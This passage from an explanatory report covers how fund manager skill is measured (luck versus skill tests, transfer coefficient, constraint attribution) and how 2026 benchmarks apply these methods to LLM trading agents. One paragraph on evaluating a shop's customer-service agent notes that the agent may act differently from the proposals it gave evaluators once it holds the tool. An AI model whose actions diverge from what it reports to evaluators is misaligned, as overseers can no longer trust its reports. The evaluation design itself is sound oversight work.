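where wⱼ is the weight of share j in the fund, rⱼ its return, and Gⱼ the return of its group. If a fund has 60% in a share that earned 10% while its group earned 8%, and 40% in one that earned 11% while its group earned 12%, selectivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8 points. The formula is the selection effect from performance attribution, calculated with the manager's actual weights and with 125 narrow groups in place of sectors.

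Daniel and colleagues applied the method to more than 2,500 funds from 1975 to 1994. Fund managers, especially those running aggressive growth funds, showed some ability to pick shares but none to move into the right kinds of shares at the right time. The average gain from picking was small, roughly the size of the management fee.

Because each share has its own benchmark, the overall comparison adjusts when a manager changes style. But the method requires knowing what the fund held, and reports that list holdings a few times a year miss whatever the manager bought and sold in between. The result can also depend on how the benchmark is matched. In *Benchmarking Money Manager Performance* (2009), Chan, Dimmock and Lakonishok studied several procedures for matching funds by size and value. For 43% of portfolios, two seemingly interchangeable methods differed by more than 2.5 percentage points,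 which could easily decide whether a manager keeps the job.

### How many funds would look skilled by luck?

Even with a perfect benchmark, some unskilled managers will have excellent records, because there are so many managers. Fama and French estimated how many unskilled managers would have such records. They took the monthly returns of active US share funds from January 1984 to September 2006, with an average of 1,308 funds in the sample. From each fund's returns they subtracted its estimated alpha, which set true skill to zero but left the ups and downs intact. Then, 10,000 times, they built an artificial history by drawing months at random, with repeats allowed, and estimated every fund's alpha again.

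The result shows what an industry would look like if nobody had skill. Fama and French compared funds by t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error, to put short and long records on the same footing. According to Cochrane and Moskowitz, about 2.5% of funds should have a t-statistic above 1.96 by luck alone. In a group of 1,308, about 33 funds could therefore show clients a "statistically significant" record.

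Fama and French found few funds with enough skill to cover their costs. Before fees, both the best and the worst records were more extreme than luck would produce, so some managers added value and others destroyed it. True alphas with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year fitted the data well. On that estimate, only about 2.3% of managers can add more than 2.5 percentage points a year before fees.

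We should expect an average near zero because all investors together hold the market. If passive investors earn the market return, active investors as a group must also earn it before costs, so one manager can beat the market only if other investors trail it. Active funds as a group, weighted by size, had an alpha between −0.05% and +0.13% a year before expenses, depending on whether the regression included momentum, and between −0.81% and −1.00% after expenses.

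A similar experiment had produced a very different result. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, calculated that luck alone should give nine US funds an alpha of at least 10% a year over five years, but they found 29 such funds. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, investigated the disagreement by running both procedures on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled.

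Both procedures had faults. Kosowski and colleagues reshuffled each fund separately, which ignored the tendency of funds to do well or badly together, and their test found skill too often even when no fund had any. Fama and French reshuffled whole months for all funds at once. A fund with 23 months of returns could then have as few as 11 in an artificial history, and such short histories produce extreme t-statistics. This made the range of results that luck could explain too wide, so funds with real skill did not stand out. After correcting the Fama–French method, Harvey and Liu found evidence of skill between the two original results.

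A test that fails to find skill may therefore just be weak. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, examined another popular method for separating luck from skill. In simulations based on real data, it classed 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having zero alpha. Alphas of this size are hard to detect because they are small compared with the noise in returns. If a manager's true alpha is 2 points a year and the unexplained part of the fund's return has a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 only after (2 × 6 / 2)² = 36 years of data. Few careers last that long, so a finding of "no significant skill" for a single manager is almost no evidence that the manager lacks skill.

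### Percentages or dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, objected to measuring skill as a percentage. They built on Berk and Green's 2004 model, in which some managers are skilled but good ideas run out as a fund grows. Investors send money to skilled managers until the return after fees is no better than an index fund's. In this model, even a very skilled manager can have zero alpha after fees, because investors have found the manager and the manager has collected the proceeds as fees.

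Berk and van Binsbergen therefore multiply alpha before fees by the size of the fund:

value added = assets × (return before fees − benchmark return)

A manager who beats the benchmark by 2 percentage points with $20 million adds $400,000 a year. One who beats it by 0.1 points with $1 billion adds $1 million, and so ranks higher on dollars added despite the smaller alpha. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers on this measure persisted for as long as ten years.

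Berk and van Binsbergen also changed the benchmark, using the index funds that Vanguard offered at the time. According to Cochrane and Moskowitz, Berk and van Binsbergen objected that the academic factors leave out trading costs, and that investors in the 1970s did not know about value and momentum and could not have traded these factors even if they had. Fama and French cite the negative alphas after fees as evidence against the Berk–Green model, which predicts zero. Switching to tradeable benchmarks brings the average alpha back to about zero, so part of the dispute about skill comes from the choice of benchmark.

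A saver choosing a fund needs the percentage after fees, while someone asking how much a manager takes out of the market needs the dollar amount. But a bad benchmark can still distort the dollar amount. A $10 billion fund that merely copied the S&P 500 would seem to add about $80 million a year under the four-factor model.

### Trades that a computer can predict

Another way to look for skill is to measure how much of a manager's behaviour a machine can imitate. In *Mimicking Finance*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained fairly simple AI models on the past trades of active US share funds and on data about the funds, the companies and the market. The models predicted whether the manager would buy, sell or hold each position in the coming quarter. From 1990 to 2023, they were right 71% of the time on average, significantly more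 often than a rule that always guesses the most common action.

Managers who had long tenures or ran many funds were easier to predict. Those who had more of their own money in the fund or faced more competition were harder to predict. Over the four quarters after the trades, the least predictable managers outperformed the most predictable by a cumulative 0.79%, and controls for known sources of risk did not change this. Shares in which managers' trades were hardest to predict beat those in which they were easiest to predict by an annualised 4.24 percentage points in the next quarter.

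Cohen and colleagues interpret the predictable part as routine work that clients should not pay much for, and argue that skill lies in the rest. This extends the logic of the factor regression, which removes returns that any investor could earn mechanically. A model trained on a manager's own history also removes trades that the client could copy without the manager.

The 71% doesn't measure how much of the industry lacks skill, though. The models predict the direction of a trade, not its size or whether it makes money, and "hold" counts as a correct prediction. A manager who consistently applies a sound method will be predictable. A manager whose mandate leaves little choice will very likely be predictable too, such as the manager of a fund that must sell any company that grows past a size limit. An unpredictable trade may come from a new insight or a whim, and the link between predictability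 and performance can't show which, because it holds only on average.

### What makes a reference usable

Whoever judges the manager has to choose the benchmark before the returns are known. Roll's argument implies that someone who already has the returns can look for an index that gives the ranking they want. The funds Sensoy studied show that choosing the benchmark early is not enough if the manager chooses it, so the client or an independent analyst should choose it and check that it still matches what the fund holds.

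The reference also has to be investable. *What Is An Index?* (Lo, 2015) proposes calling any portfolio strategy an index if it is transparent, open to investment and run entirely by rules. This definition covers much more than the familiar market indices, including a fixed rule for buying cheap shares, but it excludes comparisons that exist only on paper. HML, for example, requires selling expensive shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The standard calculation of HML leaves out the trading costs a real investor would have paid.

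Finally, the benchmark must be subject to the same limits as the manager, so an index full of technology shares is unsuitable if the client has barred the manager from buying them.

The reference also has to reflect which decisions the manager was free to make. Cochrane and Moskowitz describe a manager who buys only an S&P 500 fund, but holds more or less of it according to a secret signal. If the analyst's reference follows the manager's changing exposure month by month, the alpha is zero, and the manager will object that knowing when to change was the skill. That objection is fair if the mandate allowed the manager to vary the exposure, and the reference should then hold exposure constant. If the client ordered each change, the timing was the client's decision, so the reference should change with it.

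## How much of a manager's skill survives the constraints?

Comparing a manager with a benchmark portfolio that obeys the same rules shows whether the manager beat a passive investor under those rules, but not how much better the manager would have done without them. Two managers with equally good forecasts can earn very different returns if one may act on every forecast and the other on only a few. Researchers in the investment industry account for this with a formula that combines the accuracy of the forecasts, the number of separate bets, and how closely the portfolio follows the forecasts.

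### Accuracy and the number of bets

Richard Grinold published the first version in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management". It predicts a manager's information ratio, which is the active return divided by its volatility. Active return here excludes anything the fund earned by moving with the whole market. The simplest derivation assumes that once the market's movement is removed, the returns of different shares are unrelated.

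For share i, let fᵢ be the manager's forecast of this remaining return and σᵢ its volatility. The active weight wᵢ is the fund's weight in the share minus the benchmark's. The manager wants a high return but dislikes risk, and so chooses the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢfᵢ − λ Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

where λ is the strength of the dislike. Setting the derivative to zero gives wᵢ = fᵢ / (2λσᵢ²), so the manager bets more on strong forecasts and less on volatile shares. With these weights, the expected active return is Σ(fᵢ/σᵢ)² / (2λ) and its volatility is √Σ(fᵢ/σᵢ)² / (2λ). Dividing one by the other removes λ:

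information ratio = √Σ(fᵢ/σᵢ)²

The forecasts should also be no bolder than the manager's accuracy justifies. The information coefficient, IC, is the correlation between the forecasts and what then happened. Grinold's rule is fᵢ = IC × σᵢ × Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the manager's score for the share, on a scale with an average of zero and a variance of one. If IC is 0.05 and a share has a volatility of 30%, even an excellent score of +2 justifies a forecast of only 3 percentage points. The squared scores of N shares add up to N, so

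information ratio = IC × √N

A small edge can therefore be valuable if the manager uses it often. A manager who is right on 52.5% of up-or-down calls has an IC of 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05. With 100 independent calls a year, the information ratio is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and with 400 it is 1.0.

Grinold called the number of independent bets "breadth". Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, warns that many practitioners wrongly use the number of shares instead, which makes the predicted ratio too high. In one example, a manager's forecasts for 2,500 shares all line up with a single influence on the market. This influence is only 5% as volatile as the shares' independent movements, yet it reduces the square root of breadth from 50 to below 20.

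Menchero also describes an extension by Ding and Martin, in which a manager's accuracy rises and falls for all shares at once. If IC averages 0.05 but has a standard deviation of 0.10 from period to period, the information ratio can't exceed 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 per period, however many shares the manager covers.

### The transfer coefficient

Grinold's law gives the best result a manager can expect, because it assumes complete freedom to hold the ideal weights. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002), in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, added a term for the freedom the manager really has. For any set of weights, the expected active return is Σwᵢfᵢ. Each term equals (fᵢ/σᵢ) × (wᵢσᵢ), the forecast per unit of risk times the risk taken on that share. The transfer coefficient, TC, is the correlation between these two quantities, with both measured from zero:

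TC = Σ wᵢfᵢ / (√Σ(fᵢ/σᵢ)² × √Σ(wᵢσᵢ)²)

In the denominator, the left-hand root is the information ratio of an unconstrained manager and the right-hand root is the volatility of the fund's active return. Rearranging gives

information ratio = TC × IC × √N

The transfer coefficient (TC) is 1 when the manager holds the ideal weights. Menchero proves that it also equals the predicted correlation between the fund's active return and the active return of the portfolio the same manager would hold without constraints.

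An invented example shows how a rule lowers TC. An index holds two large companies at 48% each and two small ones at 2% each, all equally volatile. The manager expects one large and one small company (the favourites) to beat the index, and the other two (the laggards) to trail it by the same amount. The ideal active weights are +10 percentage points in each favourite and −10 in each laggard. But the client bans short sales, and the small laggard is only 2% of the index, so its active weight can't go below −2. At the same overall risk, the best active weights the manager can choose are +8.8 in each favourite, −15.6 in the large laggard and −2 in the small one. TC is then 0.88, so the manager can expect 12% less return above the index for the same risk.

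Clarke and colleagues found that real constraints typically produce coefficients between 0.3 and 0.8. *The cost of constraint* (Capon, 2002), a magazine report on the research, gives a coefficient of 0.73 under a limit on trading to 50% of the portfolio a year. Adding a ban on short sales and a requirement to match the index's mix of large and small companies reduced it to 0.3. Funds that could sell short reached 0.7 to 0.8.

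For a fund that can't sell short, taking more active risk usually lowers the coefficient, because the ban then blocks more of the positions the manager wants. The ban can also affect the benchmark used to judge the manager. *Rethinking Mutual Fund Performance* (DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal, 2026) found very different fund rankings when the benchmark portfolio couldn't sell short either.

Some rules lower a fund's return without lowering the transfer coefficient. *Decomposing the Impact of Portfolio Constraints* (2009), from the index company MSCI, distinguishes rules that only scale a portfolio's risk from rules that force unwanted bets, which carry risk but no expected return. A risk limit that halves every active weight halves both the expected active return and its volatility, so the information ratio stays the same.

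### Separating signal from noise

TC describes what a manager should expect. To explain what happened in a particular month or year, Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, compare the actual weights with a scaled-down copy of the ideal ones. The difference for each share is the "weight not taken":

cᵢ = wᵢ − TC × wᵢ*

where wᵢ* is the ideal active weight at the same overall risk. The full list of these differences is the weight-not-taken vector. In the example of four companies, it is:

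| Active weight, in points | Large favourite | Small favourite | Large laggard | Small laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | +10.0 | +10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Ideal × 0.88 | +8.8 | +8.8 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Actual | +8.8 | +8.8 | −15.6 | −2.0 |
| Weight not taken | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.8 | +6.8 |

The ban has left the fund with 6.8 points too much of the small laggard and 6.8 points too little of the large one. If the small laggard does 10 percentage points better than the large one, the fund gains 0.68 points, although the manager rated the two equally. If the large laggard does better by the same amount, the fund loses 0.68 points. Clarke and colleagues call these gains and losses noise, and their expected value is zero.

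Their formula splits the realised active return exactly into two parts:

signal = TC × realised IC × √N × D × σ

noise = √(1 − TC²) × noise coefficient × √N × D × σ

The realised IC is the correlation between the forecasts and the returns of that period, both adjusted for risk. The noise coefficient is the same kind of correlation between the weights not taken and the returns. N is the number of shares, and σ is the fund's active risk, meaning the volatility of active return that the manager planned for. D measures how widely the shares' returns spread out relative to their usual volatility, and is normally close to 1. The 2006 version also allows for correlations between shares. It replaces the separate volatilities with a covariance matrix, Ω, so that

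TC = f′w / (√(f′Ω⁻¹f) × √(w′Ωw))

where f and w are the lists of forecasts and active weights.

The law predicts that, over many periods, forecasts account for a share TC² of the variation in active return and noise accounts for the remaining 1 − TC². With a TC of 0.8, forecasts account for 64% of the variation. With a TC of 0.3, they account for only 9%, so the manager will often perform badly after forecasting well, or the reverse. Clarke told Capon that managers in this position might "wonder why they are even bothering to forecast stock returns".

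Clarke and colleagues tested these predictions in *Performance Attribution and the Fundamental Law* (2005), using 108 months of data on two portfolios built from the same forecasts, only one of which could sell short. The average information ratio was reasonably close to the prediction. The forecasts explained more of the variation than TC² implied, and Clarke and colleagues think this was because market conditions and the quality of the forecasts changed over the nine years. The 9% is therefore a rough guide for a real fund.

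### Twenty-one countries in September 2004

The 2006 paper works through one month in full. It treats each of the 21 countries in EAFE, an index of developed markets outside North America, as a single share. The fund may not sell short, its weight in any country may not differ from the index's by more than 20 percentage points, and it must have the same exposure to the world market as the index. The paper assumes an active risk of 1% a month and an IC of 0.10.

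The forecasts would produce an information ratio of 0.450 a month without the rules but produce only 0.302 under them, so TC is 0.302 / 0.450 = 0.671. The fund holds only seven of the 21 countries. The ideal portfolio has 33 percentage points less in France than the index does, but the fund can go only 9 points below the index, because that is France's whole weight. In the United Kingdom, the ideal portfolio has 21 points more than the index, while the real one has slightly less. An analyst who saw only the holdings would think the manager had a mildly negative view of British shares.

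In September 2004, the fund returned 1.21% and the index 0.80%, an active return of 0.41%. The realised IC was 0.068, the noise coefficient 0.058 and D 1.005. The terms common to both parts are √21 × 1.005 × 1% = 4.61%, so

signal = 0.671 × 0.068 × 4.61% = 0.21%

noise = 0.741 × 0.058 × 4.61% = 0.20%

Almost half of the lead came from the side effects of the rules. The published weights and returns show these effects for single countries. The forecasts called for a big bet against Australia, but the ban on short sales limited it. Australian shares then did well, so the limit added 0.40 points. The fund also held no Norwegian shares, although the ideal portfolio had 9 points more of them than the index. Norway had the best month of all, and missing it subtracted 0.63 points.

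With the ideal weights, the same forecasts would have earned 0.068 × 4.61% = 0.31%. The constrained fund earned 0.41%, so the constraints raised the return that month, although the manager could have expected them to lower it by about a third. A single month is weak evidence of how much a constraint lowers returns on average.

Even the signal may be luck rather than skill. Clarke and colleagues assigned the scores to the countries at random, to illustrate the arithmetic. The 0.21% is correctly labelled as signal because the forecasts matched the returns slightly, but they did so by chance. With 21 countries, random scores produce a realised IC with a standard deviation of about 1/√21 = 0.22, so a value of 0.068 is unremarkable. The decomposition removes the noise that the constraints added, but it takes many periods of data to tell whether the forecasts were any good.

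### How long skill takes to show

After T years, the expected t-statistic is the yearly information ratio times √T, so it reaches 2 after (2 / information ratio)² years. The manager with a 2-point alpha and 6 points of noise, who needed 36 years, had a ratio of one third. A manager whose forecasts justify a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years if nothing stands in the way. Constraints multiply the wait by 1/TC²:

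| Transfer coefficient | Information ratio | Years to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 178 |

Even then the manager has only about an even chance of passing, since the actual t-statistic is about as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. A client who requires statistically significant returns will almost never trust a tightly constrained manager.

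The wait is much shorter if the client has the manager's forecasts. The realised IC compares forecasts with returns and doesn't involve the fund's holdings, so the constraints don't affect it. For independent shares, random forecasts give a yearly IC with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so the t-statistic of the average IC over T years is IC × √N × √T, which is the unconstrained information ratio times √T. The manager with a coefficient of 0.5 can therefore demonstrate forecasting skill in 16 years instead of 64.

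### Dividing the cost among several rules

A client who learns that the rules greatly reduce the value of the manager's skill will want to know which one to relax. The transfer coefficient doesn't show this, because it measures the combined effect of all the rules. The optimiser, the software that calculates the best permitted weights, can also produce a shadow price for each rule, which is the rate at which the manager's objective (expected return minus a penalty for risk) improves as the client loosens that rule. A rule that makes no difference to the portfolio has a shadow price of zero.

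As Durin (2014) recounts in *Signal-wise performance attribution for constrained portfolio optimisation*, Grinold and Easton used these prices in 1998 to divide a portfolio exactly between the forecasts and the rules. For unrelated shares, the condition for the best weights becomes

2λσᵢ²wᵢ = fᵢ − Σ πⱼaᵢⱼ

where πⱼ is the shadow price of rule j and aᵢⱼ is the amount that each unit of share i counts towards that rule's limit. Dividing by 2λσᵢ² expresses the actual weights as the ideal weights plus one small portfolio for each rule.

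Suppose the client in the four-company example also caps each small company at 5% of the fund. The manager's dislike of risk stays the same, and this time the manager doesn't enlarge other bets to restore the fund's overall risk. Each rule's portfolio includes the offsetting trades that keep the fund's weights adding up to 100%:

| Active weight, in points | Large favourite | Small favourite | Large laggard | Small laggard |
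|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone | +10.0 | +10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Ban on short sales | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 | +6.4 |
| 5% cap | +1.6 | −4.9 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Actual | +9.5 | +3.0 | −10.5 | −2.0 |

If the small favourite beats the index by 8 percentage points, the small laggard trails it by 8, and the large companies match it, the forecasts alone would earn 1.60 points. The ban's portfolio loses 0.68 points and the cap's loses 0.52, which leaves the actual active return of 0.40.

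These figures divide up the total cost, but they don't predict what the client would gain by dropping one rule. Rerunning the example without the cap raises the return by 0.35 points, not 0.52. Dropping only the ban raises it by 0.45, not 0.68. In both cases, the remaining rule blocks part of the gain. Dropping both rules raises the return by 1.20, much more than the two separate gains combined. A client considering a change should therefore rerun the optimiser under the new rules.

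*Constraint attribution* (Stubbs and Vandenbussche, 2010) later extended the method to rules and costs that change abruptly at some point, which ordinary calculus can't handle. Durin points out that the method still doesn't cover rules about whole numbers, such as a maximum number of trades.

Durin also points out that the attribution can be hard to interpret. Suppose a fund combines two forecasting methods, one that favours cheap shares and one that favours recent winners. Both would have made money without constraints, but the portfolio attributed to the ban lost more than they earned. The attribution is exact, but the manager can't tell from it which method the ban hurts more, and so which to cut. Durin solves this by converting the rules into extra costs and risks and charging these to each method.

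All of this requires access to the optimiser, because someone who has only the holdings can't separate the rules from the forecasts, even in principle. CFA Institute (2014) summarises a proof that forecasts and constraints are interchangeable in this kind of calculation. In the example, a manager with no constraints would hold exactly the same four weights if they liked the large favourite and had only a weak opinion of the small one.

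Analysts outside the firm can still look for the effects of common rules. CIO's *Real Talk on Performance Attribution* describes how Sanne De Boer and Vishv Jeet add terms for two of these effects to the standard factor regression. A fund that can't sell short gains little by avoiding a bad company unless that company is a large part of the index. A fund with a trading limit tends to keep shares that have been cheap for years and is slow to buy ones that have only just become cheap. The published version, *Aligning factor attribution with latent exposures* (2016), represents the short-selling ban with the absolute size of the fund's exposures and the trading limit with their past values. In a 30-year backtest, the added terms substantially reduced the part of the return that the standard method attributed to stock selection or left unexplained, so some of what looked like stock picking was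 the effect of the rules.

### When a constraint helps

The law assumes that the manager's forecasts and risk estimates, which define the ideal portfolio, are correct. Under that assumption, a constraint can only do harm on average, because TC can't exceed 1. If the forecasts are wrong, following them closely makes things worse. A manager with an IC of −0.02, for example, loses less with a TC of 0.3 than with one of 0.8.

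*Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) examines this problem for estimates of risk. An investor who wants the least volatile mix of 500 shares has to estimate about 125,000 variances and covariances, usually from at most a few hundred months of returns. Many of the estimates will be far off. An optimiser sells short the shares that seem to move most strongly with the others. For many of these shares the estimate is too high by chance, so the optimiser makes its largest bets where the errors are largest.

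A ban on short sales limits the damage. Jagannathan and Ma proved that imposing the ban gives the same portfolio as lowering the covariances of the affected shares and then optimising without a ban. This resembles shrinkage, which statisticians often use to improve noisy estimates by pulling extreme values towards the average. The ban can therefore reduce risk even when the portfolio with the lowest true risk includes short positions.

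Jagannathan and Ma tested this on US shares from 1968 to 1999. Each April, they picked 500 shares at random, estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months and held the resulting portfolio for a year. The ban helped when the estimates were poor. With it in place, even the crudest estimates gave a portfolio with a volatility of about 12% a year, compared with 17% for an equal holding of all 500 shares, and more sophisticated estimates did no better. But when they began with better estimates, which a factor model had already smoothed, adding the ban raised volatility by 8 to 14%.

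These results concern risk. When Jagannathan and Ma also used past average returns as forecasts, the portfolios did worse than those that ignored returns, with or without the ban on short sales. The return estimates were too noisy for the ban to make them useful. *A Generalized Approach to Portfolio Optimization* extends the analysis to limits on the overall size of the weights, with the ban as a special case.

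A constraint can also help because it contains information about returns. *Performance Attribution for Portfolio Constraints* (Lo and Zhang, 2025) adds a separate term for this. Suppose a client excludes a fifth of all shares on ethical grounds, share returns have a standard deviation of 20%, and the correlation between being allowed and return is 0.05. By the formula in the paper's online appendix, the excluded shares are expected to earn 2 percentage points less than the average share, and the allowed ones 0.5 points more. As with the ban on technology shares, the client gets the credit for this gain.

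Clients also impose constraints for reasons unrelated to the average return. *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?* (Almazan, Brown and colleagues, 2004) studied the restrictions on US share funds from 1994 to 2000. The patterns were consistent with funds choosing restrictions to suit their circumstances. For example, restrictions were more common where more of a fund's directors were insiders. Insiders may supervise a manager less strictly than independent directors do, and fixed rules could make up for that.

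The pension funds in Capon's report wanted to prevent reckless investments and to keep each manager in an assigned style, so that the whole pension plan stayed balanced. One pension manager asked how anyone could objectively measure managers who could do whatever they wanted. But rules don't always reduce risk. In the early 1990s, many bond managers who were not allowed to buy risky bonds instead bought complicated notes with top credit ratings. The notes complied with the rules but lost heavily when US interest rates rose in 1994. TC would not have revealed this danger, because it measures how well a portfolio follows the manager's forecasts, not whether the risk estimates behind them are sound.

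### What the method needs, and what an AI agent could supply

To calculate a transfer coefficient and a realised information coefficient, an analyst needs the forecasts that the manager recorded for every share before applying the constraints, including shares the manager was not allowed to buy or sell. The analyst also needs the risk estimates, the portfolio weights and enough periods to average out luck. The forecasts are the hardest to get, because many managers never write them down as numbers. Even a written record can be misleading, since a manager who can't sell short has little reason to study companies worth shorting. The constraint then affects the forecasts, and the calculated transfer coefficient will be too high.

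Some AI systems produce the record automatically. A-Team Insight's *Why SimCorp’s AI Alpha Paper with Axyon AI is Really a Platform Play* describes a backtest in which one company's AI model ranks shares and another company's optimiser turns the rankings into a portfolio. The rankings exist before any portfolio constraint applies. A language-model agent usually reads its rules and chooses its action in one process, so no separate forecast exists unless the evaluator asks for one.

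For the online shop's agent, the evaluator could show it each ticket without the returns policy and ask how it would resolve the case and how likely each possible reply is to satisfy the customer. The harness would store the answers before loading the rules. Comparing the proposals with the agent's later actions would correspond to the transfer coefficient, and comparing the predictions with customers' reactions would correspond to the IC. The harness could also log every action it blocks, such as an attempted refund on day 40. This log is easier to collect but less complete, because an agent given the 30-day rule may never attempt the refund. The proposals also have a weakness, since the agent may act differently from its proposals when it has the tool.

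The fund analyst can score forecasts that the manager never acted on, because the stock market publishes the return of every share, including those the fund was barred from holding. The shop also has no record of how a customer would have reacted to a refund that it didn't allow. To score the blocked proposals, the evaluator has to carry them out somewhere, for example with simulated customers and a copy of the order database.

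## Do AI trading agents show skill, or only carry out their instructions?

Several 2026 studies applied fund attribution to AI trading agents, reran the same agents in the same market under different instructions, or did both. They found little evidence that agents pick shares well, but clear evidence that an operator's instructions and settings change what agents do.

### Beating the market by holding less of it

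Jackson Wang's *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* describes rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays three periods of the US stock market. The market rose from January to November 2026 and fell for most of 2022. In 2020 it lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and then recovered. An agent starts with $100,000 and may hold up to ten of 56 large companies, without borrowing or selling short. After the market closes on every fifth day, the agent receives prices, indicators, headlines and a list of its holdings, and replies with orders. These fill at the next day's opening price and incur trading costs. The standard prompt explains the task and the reply format but doesn't specify a trading style.

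Replaying headlines with careless timing can make an agent look more skilled than it is. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. When headlines were matched to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, partly because a headline published at 16:05 counted as known at the 16:00 close. When each headline appeared only after its minute of publication, and trades filled at the next opening, the same rule lost 0.07% per trade. The benchmark uses the second method.

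Six models from four companies made 91 runs. The table shows each model's average return in the runs that hid company names and dates, alongside some passive and mechanical strategies for comparison. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| Return, in % | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
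| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| SPY | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 companies, equally weighted | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

Every model beat SPY by 10 to 20 points in 2022, but the agents had invested only 44% of their money on average and kept the rest in cash, so they would have lost much less than SPY with any ordinary selection of shares. In 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat SPY by 8 points but trailed an equal-weighted portfolio of the 56 companies by 15. Wang chose them from companies that are large today, so most had done well since 2020, and SPY was too easy a benchmark.

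Wang then ran a four-factor regression on each run to separate alpha from exposure to the market, company size, growth and momentum. No run had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. In the median run, the exposures made up 78% of the return, ignoring the sign of each part. A single run is a weak test because its alpha has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so an alpha had to reach roughly 14 points to be significant. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so the agents' choice of shares added nothing on average and may have lost money.

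Chance also made it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model over the same period with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by about as much. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Organizers of a live contest can't rerun the same period to measure this variation. For example, HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports which models led after six weeks of live currency trading, but their lead may be mostly luck.

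### Ten larger models in China

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten larger models on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, covers January 2024 to April 2026. It replaces share codes and dates with aliases, and the agent can query six tools for price data but receives no news. Instead of fitting one regression to a fund's history, the benchmark fits one across all shares each day:

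rᵢₜ = f₀ₜ + Σₖ xᵢₖₜ₋₁ λₖₜ + εᵢₜ

Here rᵢₜ is the return of share i on day t, and f₀ₜ is the part common to all shares. xᵢₖₜ₋₁ measures how strongly the share displayed style k, such as momentum or volatility, on the day before, and λₖₜ is the return to that style. εᵢₜ is the remaining return, which is specific to the share. An agent's selection alpha for the day is the sum of these specific returns, each multiplied by the agent's weight in the share. The method resembles matching each holding to a group of similar shares, but it uses nine styles and the agent's daily holdings.

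| Model | Return of the median run, in % | Market and style, in points | Selection, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +71.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +51.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +58.0 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +51.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +56.0 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +47.0 | −13.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +8.3 | +61.9 | −38.5 |
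| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +61.6 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | +67.0 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | +54.1 | −77.8 |

Five agents beat the index, which returned 36.9%, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and +0.2 points over more than two years is no evidence of skill. Ranking the agents by selection alpha instead of return moved Claude Opus 4.7 from fourth to first and GPT-5.5 from second to sixth.

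Part of GPT-5.5's fall comes from how the figures were calculated. The returns are compounded and come from the median run, whereas the attribution adds up daily contributions and averages them over runs. The two parts of GPT-5.5's attribution add up to 36.9 points, which already places it fifth. Ranking by selection instead of by the attribution's totals changes the order only slightly.

In the attribution, market and style exposure gave every agent between 47 and 71 points, which explains why most of them made money. The contribution from selection varied by 78 points across agents and explains most of the differences between them. Ibbotson and Kaplan found a similar difference between what explains a fund's own return and what explains why funds differ. The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14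 to 44 times for the others.

One experiment did produce a significant alpha. QuantPedia's *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises a paper by Steven Edwards, who asked a model to choose shares as 100 different kinds of investor. The combined portfolio was tested only on months after the model's training data ended, and it earned an alpha of 9.65% a year. QuantPedia attributes the alpha to the model's preference for large technology companies, which rose strongly during the AI boom. That explanation is plausible, but the regression can't rule out that the model had good reasons to expect the rise. A single request with no persona gave 92% of the same portfolio, so the 100 personas contributed very little.

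### Comparing each trade with a random one

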